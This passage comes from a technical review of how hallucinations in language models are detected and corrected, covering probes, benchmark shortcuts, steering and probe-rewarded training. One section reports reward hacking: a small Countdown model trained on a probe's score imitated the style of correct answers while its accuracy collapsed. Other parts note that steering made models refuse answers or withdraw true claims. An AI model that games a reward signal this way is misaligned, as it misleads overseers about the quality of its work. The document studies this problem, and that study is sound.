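Both detectors scored higher on the combined data than on any single task, which suggests that differences between tasks accounted for much of the overall score. The detectors could have used these differences, because another linear probe perfectly identified the prompts for data descriptions, which contain JSON (a format for structured data), from the hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues' RAGTruth results for each writer also combine the three tasks, so the same differences may have raised those scores.

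Shuffling the labels, a common check, would miss this shortcut. The researcher randomly reassigns the test labels among the responses and recalculates the AUROC. The average over many shuffles will be about 0.5 for any detector, including the naive classifier, because shuffling also breaks the link between the task and the label. The spread of the shuffled scores is more useful because it shows how high a detector could score by luck.

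Shuffling labels only within each task does reveal the shortcut, because data descriptions keep their 82% error rate and the naive classifier still scores 0.71. A detector has to beat its own shuffled score to show that it responds to something other than the task. Researchers can also give every question a random label and retrain the probe. If the new probe predicts the random labels in the test set, the same questions must appear in both the training and test data.

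### The text control in PARALLAX

In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods, including several of their own, on six datasets. They ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

The paper divides the datasets into two groups, "teacher-forced" and "live-generated". In the teacher-forced datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. In the live-generated datasets (RAGTruth and HaluBench), a model wrote each response freely and the labels were added afterwards.

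Their text control compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer and uses no hidden states. If a detector's AUROC is less than 0.05 above the control's, they treat its score as a possible artefact of the text. The table shows results for the control and eight of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MedHallu | Legal | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
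|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 | none |
| DRIFT probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
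| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The DRIFT probe is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, unrelated to the January paper of the same name. It averages the hidden states of the response at each of four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. It then subtracts one average from the other for every pair of layers, giving six differences. A logistic regression takes these differences, their lengths and the similarity of each pair of averages as inputs. A simpler version that used the averages themselves did about as well, so the differences between layers seem to add little.

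In a second test on HaluEval, the DRIFT probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 on supplied answers to 0.62 on answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself. This is good evidence that most of the original score depended on the supplied answers. The mean-shift direction from paired examples failed similarly on a chat model's own answers.

The supervised probes did much better on HaluBench. Across all 12 models, the DRIFT probe and Azaria and Mitchell's probe both averaged 0.88, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only these two kinds of probe are consistently reliable, and that most established methods are near chance once the artefacts are removed.

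### Problems with PARALLAX's evidence

The text control uses the reference answer, so it is not a fair baseline for a detector. It can find wrong answers even if nothing in their wording reveals that they are wrong. On the legal questions, the control scored 0.89, while every method in the table except activation variance scored between 0.48 and 0.55. If the wording alone had revealed the errors, the trained probes would probably have detected them too.

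The published formula for the control is also incomplete. It gives a single similarity for each pair of answers, so the correct answer and the hallucinated one would get the same score, and the AUROC on balanced pairs would be 0.5, not the reported 0.98. The researchers must have calculated something the formula doesn't show.

Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other:

- The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main table gives 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much the hidden states differ across ten responses. It also gives 0.39 for a method called PRISM.
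- The text control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the table and about 0.50 in a diagram.
- The DRIFT probe scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main table and 0.89 in the table that verifies high scores.

If 0.78 is correct, at least one method works on RAGTruth. The 0.27 for activation variance on TruthfulQA is also puzzling. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this low result to popular myths, which a model repeats with little variation. Reversing the scores would give 0.73, but the method includes a classifier trained on labelled examples, which should have learned that low variation goes with errors on this dataset.

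None of the six models that wrote the labelled responses in RAGTruth is among the 12 in *PARALLAX*, so "live-generated" can't mean that the tested model wrote them. If Llama-3.3-70B was given the original responses, they were teacher-forced in the usual sense, because another model had written them. If it wrote new responses but the researchers kept the old labels, the labels would belong to different text, and nearly every detector would score close to chance.

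HaluBench has a similar problem. The paper lists one set of 500 examples, with exactly 250 hallucinations, for models of very different sizes. If each model had written its own answers, the error rates would almost certainly have differed. The answers therefore probably came from the dataset, so the 0.91 result may not show how well a probe detects a model's own errors.

On HaluBench, the best probing method did about as well with 20 labelled examples as with the full training set of 400. A difference that a probe can learn from 20 examples must be large and simple. It could reflect errors in general, or it could come from style or the dataset's mix of subjects, as with the data descriptions in RAGTruth. Testing each subject separately would help show which.

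The near-chance results on RAGTruth conflict with several other studies. Rathmayr and colleagues' observer probes scored 0.88 to 0.89, and Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.64 to 0.69 on individual tasks. *PARALLAX* used a much smaller sample than Rathmayr and colleagues did, with about 400 responses for training and 100 for testing. With so few test responses, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so the test could easily miss a modest signal.

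Given these problems, the HaluEval comparison is the strongest part of the paper. It used the same probe and questions, and the main change was who wrote the answers.

### Transfer to an unseen dataset

Testing on another dataset can expose several shortcuts at once, because a new dataset usually has different topics, formats and writers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained the DRIFT probe on each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five. The best of the 30 results was 0.73, for the probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, and the rest were between 0.31 and 0.60.

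Most of these results are weak evidence about transfer, because most of the probes did poorly even on their own datasets. In the same table, only the HaluBench probe did well on its own dataset, with an AUROC of 0.80. The HaluEval probe scored 0.64 and the other four scored below 0.60. The HaluBench probe is therefore the most useful test of transfer, and it scored only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other datasets. The table also disagrees with the main results, which give own-dataset scores of 0.91 for HaluBench and 0.96 for HaluEval.

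Dubanowska and colleagues found a similar drop. They trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, which asks questions about supplied passages. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe fell from 0.75 to 0.55. Detectors trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another also did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.65.

Even a detector without a trained classifier can depend on the dataset used to choose its settings. For ReDeEP, researchers must choose the attention heads, MLP sublayers and weights. On the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for another dataset, RAGTruth.

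Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.87 on unseen medical answers, so Dubanowska and colleagues go too far in concluding that transfer to new kinds of data is currently out of reach. The probe's training responses were varied, so they probably contained fewer simple features that consistently separated true claims from false ones. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* also reports that probes transferred to text from other models, which they checked using the hidden states of smaller open-weight models.

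### Removing the question from the answer

Some detectors try to remove the information that ties a probe to one dataset. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, start from the idea that an answer's hidden state contains a lot of information about the question, including its topic. Their method, QAOD, subtracts the part of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's:

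$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

Here $h_Q$ is the hidden state at the end of the question and $h_A$ is the one at the end of the answer. Suppose $h_Q$ is (1, 1) and $h_A$ is (3, 1). The part $h_A$ shares with $h_Q$ is (2, 2), and subtracting it from $h_A$ leaves (1, −1). The method does this at every layer, selects the layers and dimensions that best separate right answers from wrong ones, and trains a small neural network on them.

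Yao and colleagues trained detectors on trivia, Google searches and SQuAD, then tested them on BioASQ, the biomedical dataset. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's probe | QAOD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.64 | 0.78 |

QAOD scored only about 0.02 lower than a version trained on BioASQ itself. A variant that also kept the question's hidden state did better when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but worse on the unseen dataset. This fits the idea that information about the question helps a detector exploit patterns that don't transfer to other datasets.

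In further tests on the two Qwen models, selecting layers and dimensions of the original answer state improved the AUROC at least as much as subtracting the question direction did. For the 14-billion-parameter model, selection raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.66, and subtraction then raised it to 0.77. For the larger model, selection raised it from 0.64 to 0.72, and subtraction then raised it to 0.78.

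A detector using only the question's hidden states scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the same test. It had no access to the answer, so it must have responded to something like the question's difficulty or type. QAOD's advantage over this baseline was only about 0.05. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would show how much of QAOD's performance comes from the answer. The transfer result comes from one unseen dataset and one random seed.

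*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) instead tracks the model's uncertainty as the conversation continues for several turns after the first answer. It reports that uncertainty fluctuates more when the conversation starts with a hallucination, and that this holds across subjects. Its SpikeScore measures the sudden changes. This score may depend less on the topic than a hidden state does, but generating the extra turns takes more computation.

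### Errors that resemble correct recall

Even when questions are matched by topic and difficulty, a detector could still be responding to how the model found its answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* that hidden states reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge of the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true.

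Suppose a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. This is wrong, but Chicago is strongly associated with Obama, so the model may have produced the answer in the same way it produces correct facts. The researchers call this an *associated hallucination*. If a model has no information about someone called Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the answer is an *unassociated hallucination*, because it depends little on her name.

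Cheang and colleagues asked base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

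They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows Llama's AUROCs from the revised paper, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026).

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
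| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The popularity score uses only the number of visits to the person's Wikipedia page. It detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe, so in such cases a probe could be responding largely to an unfamiliar name. Popularity was useless for detecting associated errors, which were mostly about well-known people. Among the least popular subjects, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated. Among the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%.

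Fine-tuning had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, and it then declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, slightly less than the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly.

Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if it depended on the person's name at least as strongly as the average correct answer did, so associated errors and correct answers were bound to look alike on that measure. They acknowledge this and report that interfering with the hidden states at the name and at the last token also had similar effects on both groups. These tests are more independent, but they still measure how the model reached its answer. A better comparison would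 also sort the correct answers by how much they depended on the name.

### What the hidden states add to the output probabilities

The original 2025 paper concludes that language models "do not encode truthfulness" and that associated errors leave "no internal cues". The revision makes the weaker claim that the hidden states *mainly* reflect recall and contain *limited* cues. This fits the results better, because the original had already reported an AUROC of 0.69 for the last-token probe on associated errors.

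That probe did much better than the answer's probability, which scored 0.49. For Mistral, the probe scored 0.63 and the answer's probability scored 0.46. Popularity also scored close to chance for Llama, so it can't explain the probe's result there. The probe might have used differences between the types of question, for instance if birth dates made up a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers. Testing each type separately would rule this out.

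Probes often beat output probabilities by more on ordinary datasets than on associated errors. On trivia answers from Llama 2 7B, Yao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for Azaria and Mitchell's probe and 0.52 for perplexity. Obscure subjects and hard questions could explain much of that gap, but they don't explain the smaller gap on associated errors as easily.

*Inside-Out* provides the clearest evidence against the strong claim. Its probe ranked answers to the same question better than the output probabilities did. The question's difficulty and the subject's fame are the same for every answer, so they could not have helped. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about whether an answer is correct, beyond whether the model recognises the subject.

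This information is too weak to warn dependably of associated errors. At one threshold in Cheang and colleagues' tests, a detector caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Out of 100 answers about the most popular people, 52 were correct and 14 were associated errors. At those rates, the detector would flag about 8 of the associated errors and 17 of the correct answers.

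## Acting on a warning signal

Even a good detector can be wrong in most of its warnings when false claims are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 50 are false. A detector that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones will flag 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so only about 30% of its warnings will be right. If 200 of the claims were false, the same detector would flag 160 false claims and 80 true ones, and two thirds of its warnings would be right.

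### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let $C_m$ be the cost of a missed error and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. If a claim has probability $p$ of being false, ignoring it costs $pC_m$ on average and flagging it costs $(1-p)C_f$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 10% probability that the claim is false. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 10% of the claims with a score of 0.1 are false. A probe trained on equal numbers of true and false claims will usually give scores that are too high when only 5% of claims are false.

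A developer can also compare thresholds directly on labelled claims from ordinary use. The table compares two thresholds on the 1,000 claims above, with invented figures for the second, higher one. Each false alarm has a weight of 1.

| Setting | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost if a missed error costs 10 | Total cost if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 50 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
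| Low threshold (catches 80%, flags 10% of true claims) | 10 | 95 | 195 | 115 |
| High threshold (catches 50%, flags 2% of true claims) | 25 | 19 | 269 | 69 |

The low threshold is best when missed errors do serious harm, but it is worse than having no detector when they do little harm. A developer can't use AUROC to choose between the two thresholds, because they belong to the same detector and so have the same AUROC.

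A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many errors. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. At a threshold of 0.7, the full system caught only 56% of the false claims, though 85% of its flags were correct. About one in six claims in that test was false. If one in twenty had been false, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have made only about 62% of the flags correct.

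### What to do with a flagged claim

| Response | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Mark it | The error stays, with a warning | The reader doubts a correct claim |
| Abstain | The error disappears | A correct answer disappears |
| Look it up | A good source can supply the right answer | The search costs time and money |
| Regenerate | The new answer may be right | The new answer may be wrong |

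Abstaining on all 135 flagged claims would remove 40 errors and 95 correct answers. *TruthRL* (2025) scores a model by a weighted sum of its correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. With the default weights of 1, 0 and −1, abstaining on these claims would lower the score by 55. It would raise the score only if a hallucination counted at least 2.4 times as much as a correct answer.

Abstaining loses fewer correct answers when the detector is more accurate. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98, which few factual detectors reach. When the model answered only the half of the problems with the highest probe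 scores, 98% of its answers were right. Without abstention, accuracy was 55% for a first attempt and 67% for the best-scoring of 16 attempts, so abstaining lost somewhere between 6 and 18 correct answers per 100 problems.

If abstention makes a system's remaining answers more accurate, people may not notice. In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), frequent refusals did not change how accurate participants thought the system's other answers were.

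Regenerating an answer helps if the model sometimes gets it right. Choosing the best-scoring of 16 attempts raised the Countdown model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but in *Inside-Out*, choosing among 1,000 attempts at hard factual questions added only 2.5 points.

Looking a claim up is the only response to a warning that adds outside information. Prasad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro searches cost $35 per 1,000. At that price, checking only the 135 flagged claims would cost about $5 instead of $35 for all 1,000, but 10 false claims would go unchecked. The model also sometimes fails to follow what the search finds, as contextual hallucinations show.

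### Steering towards the truth

If a probe has found a direction that separates true answers from false ones, pushing the hidden states towards the true side might correct an answer as the model writes it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried this on early LLaMA models. They trained a probe on each attention head's output using 5,918 true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes. At every token, they added to each selected head's output

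$$\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the head's truthful direction, $\sigma_h$ is how much its output normally varies along that direction, and $\alpha$ is a strength chosen by trial and error.

The method raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA. But "I have no comment" counts as truthful on this test, so a model that declined every question would score 100%. Li and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were and reported a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. *IDEEA* (2026) found that this method and a similar one made several models refuse to answer. Its own method, which chooses a direction for each input, avoided this.

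Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether steering turns wrong answers into right ones. Seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, answered 500 trivia questions. For each model, the researchers found the direction between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. They added it once, at one layer and the last position of the prompt, using six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. Steering corrected 0% of the errors in every model and at every strength.

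An exact zero is surprising because the seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers between them, and any change that altered many of these should have made a few right by luck. The figure was still 0% when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, although Huang and colleagues found that resampling alone gave the right answer in 6% to 7% of attempts at questions a model had confidently answered wrong. The steering may have barely affected the output, or the test may have had a fault. A comparison with random directions would help show which, but Roy and colleagues don't report one.

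Their probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and the answer's probability was a better detector in the five largest models. They acknowledge that steering at several layers or positions might work.

### Corrections gained and correct answers lost

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) counted both the errors that interventions fixed and the correct answers they broke. They used 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the 144 hazards, while a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through named medical concepts.

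| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

With strong steering, the model detected a net 15 more hazards, but it still missed three quarters of those it had missed without steering. These counts exclude harmless messages, where steering could have added false alarms.

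The probe's AUROC of 0.98 probably overstates how well Qwen's activations represented hazards. Physicians wrote 200 of the 400 messages, and 132 of those described hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages. A classifier that only detected whether a physician had written a message would have an AUROC of 0.83.

### Why a readable signal need not be a lever

A probe may read information that the rest of the model doesn't use, or something that accompanies errors without causing them, such as an obscure name. Steering also usually adds the same direction for every question, and one direction can't contain thousands of different answers. Steering can therefore correct an error only if the model has the right answer stored and the added direction helps to retrieve it.

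Even then, the direction may be entangled with other computation. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. Because the model could reach the right answers, these errors should have been good candidates for steering. A probe distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

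None of 29 steering settings produced a reliable gain on 1,273 questions. As a check, Liu successfully steered the model to refuse, so a faulty implementation is unlikely. Removing the average difference between the two groups from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to need some of the information in that difference to answer correctly. Because the signal was weak, though, the failure is little evidence about stronger ones.

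The hidden states in Liu's study were still somewhat useful for deciding when to abstain. A probe that used them to detect correct answers had an AUROC of 0.61 on new questions, compared with at most 0.57 for the uncertainty scores.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) also found that steering along medical hallucination signals did not reduce hallucination. But *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that steering along a published hallucination direction did change hallucination in both multiple-choice and open-ended tests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a direction linked to missing knowledge that made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered. Making a model more cautious is easier than making it correct, because the same change towards caution can suit many questions.

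### Training a model to correct flagged claims

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train a model rather than to steer it. They started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google, and about 20,000 prompts asking for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about five million claims from Gemma's responses and checked them with web searches. It labeled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and had too little information to judge the rest.

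The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's hidden states. The system works as follows:

1. One probe finds the words that make up each claim.
2. A second estimates whether the claim is false.
3. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the program asks Gemma to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
4. During training, a third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores withdrawals. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

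The original Gemma also checked that each response was readable and specific, and responses that failed earned nothing or a penalty.

After training, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 new prompts. In the version that produced this result, the model wrote 32 candidate responses to each flag. The probes helped choose one, and the program inserted it into the text before the model continued. Without the probes, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. The table reconstructs the result from the paper's averages.

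| Stage | False claims per response |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model without the probes | 15.8 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, minus errors resolved, plus true claims wrongly challenged | 7.4 |

The largest drop in hallucinations came after the program began inserting corrections. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary, suggests that correcting an early error prevents later claims from building on it and may make the model more careful. Even with the untrained Gemma, the same probes and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

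A claim can count as "resolved" even if the reader doesn't get the right fact. Of the false claims the probes detected, the trained model corrected 22% and withdrew 36%. It handled the other 42% badly, for example by replacing one error with another.

The system also damaged correct claims. Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none, so it no longer acted as a second check on the probes. This may be because the reward gave no credit for keeping a claim, even a true one. These false alarms occurred only about once per response, and the 58% figure already counts them as errors. In about 3% of responses, a wrong correction near the start disrupted everything after it. In one, the model declared that a real Supreme Court case did not exist and kept retracting its own statements about it.

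### The judge and the cost

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so the test can't reveal mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini's labels. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but their description of these checks gives no error rate.

They estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, compared with $3,818 for the probes. That is about 90 times as much, but the comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the data to train the probes. Checking the five million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and grading about 660,000 corrections and withdrawals would cost roughly $60,000 at the same search price, assuming one search per request. With that included, Gemini with search would cost closer to five times as much as the probes on a first project. Later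 projects on the same model could reuse the probes.

The extra training reduced hallucinations more than the labelled examples alone did. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemma to imitate examples from the probes' training data, the full system reduced hallucinations by 39%, though they tested this with only one random seed.

### Whether the model learns to satisfy the probe

A probe is an imperfect measure of truth, so a model rewarded for the probe's score might learn to raise the score without becoming more accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target.

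Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on an unchanging copy of the original Gemma, which read the text that the model in training had written. The model could therefore not raise its score by altering its own hidden states. It could still learn to write text that misled the probe, so they made several further checks:

- Gemini, which did not supply the rewards, also found fewer false claims after training.
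- The trained model made about as many claims as the original, 63.4 per response compared with 63.6.
- The reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the original model's hidden states or the trained model's.
- Gemini preferred the trained model's responses 50.9% of the time, so their general quality had not fallen noticeably.

These results are good evidence that the model did not simply learn to fool the probes during 360 training steps, though Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change this. Replacing the probes with written ratings isn't necessarily safer. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded Gemma using its own ratings of its corrections, and it hallucinated more.

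Yeung and Ramaswamy got the opposite result on Countdown. They rewarded their half-billion-parameter model only for its probe score, although an exact check was available. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the score also ended at 0.99 and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

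In the second run, the model learned to imitate the style of correct solutions. Before probe training, correct solutions contained phrases such as "step by step" more often than incorrect ones, and the probe had apparently learned this association. After probe training, every response contained at least three of seven such stylistic features, compared with 15% of responses from a model trained on the exact check. When asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model called its reasoning a step-by-step analysis and answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

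The two studies differ in too many ways to show what prevented the collapse in Gemma. Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran their probe on a separate copy of the model, but they replaced the copy with the latest version each round, so changes in the hidden states could affect the reward. Prasad and colleagues used a much larger model, probes trained on far more examples, additional checks on the text and a heavier penalty for drifting from a reference model. Countdown also tests arithmetic rather than factual recall.

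Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact check, so a wrong answer could never receive a high reward. Long factual answers have no easy exact check, but a developer could regularly compare the probe's scores with fresh web-checked labels and stop training if the two diverge. This comparison is useful even when the probe isn't part of the reward, because truth probes have failed after training that never optimised against them (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026).

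### From experiments to deployment

Goodfire presents its system as research and does not say that anyone uses it in a product. Roy and colleagues propose using a probe to block an answer or start a search before the model writes anything, but they tested neither use and say that real use would need larger studies.

Running such a system requires access to the hidden states and can take considerable computation. Goodfire's probes raised about six flags per response, so generating 32 candidates for each flag produces about 200 short passages. At the average length of 180 tokens seen in training, that is around 36,000 extra tokens for a response of at most a few thousand. Generating one candidate per flag avoids most of this computation and, by the same formula, still reduced hallucinations by about 57%.
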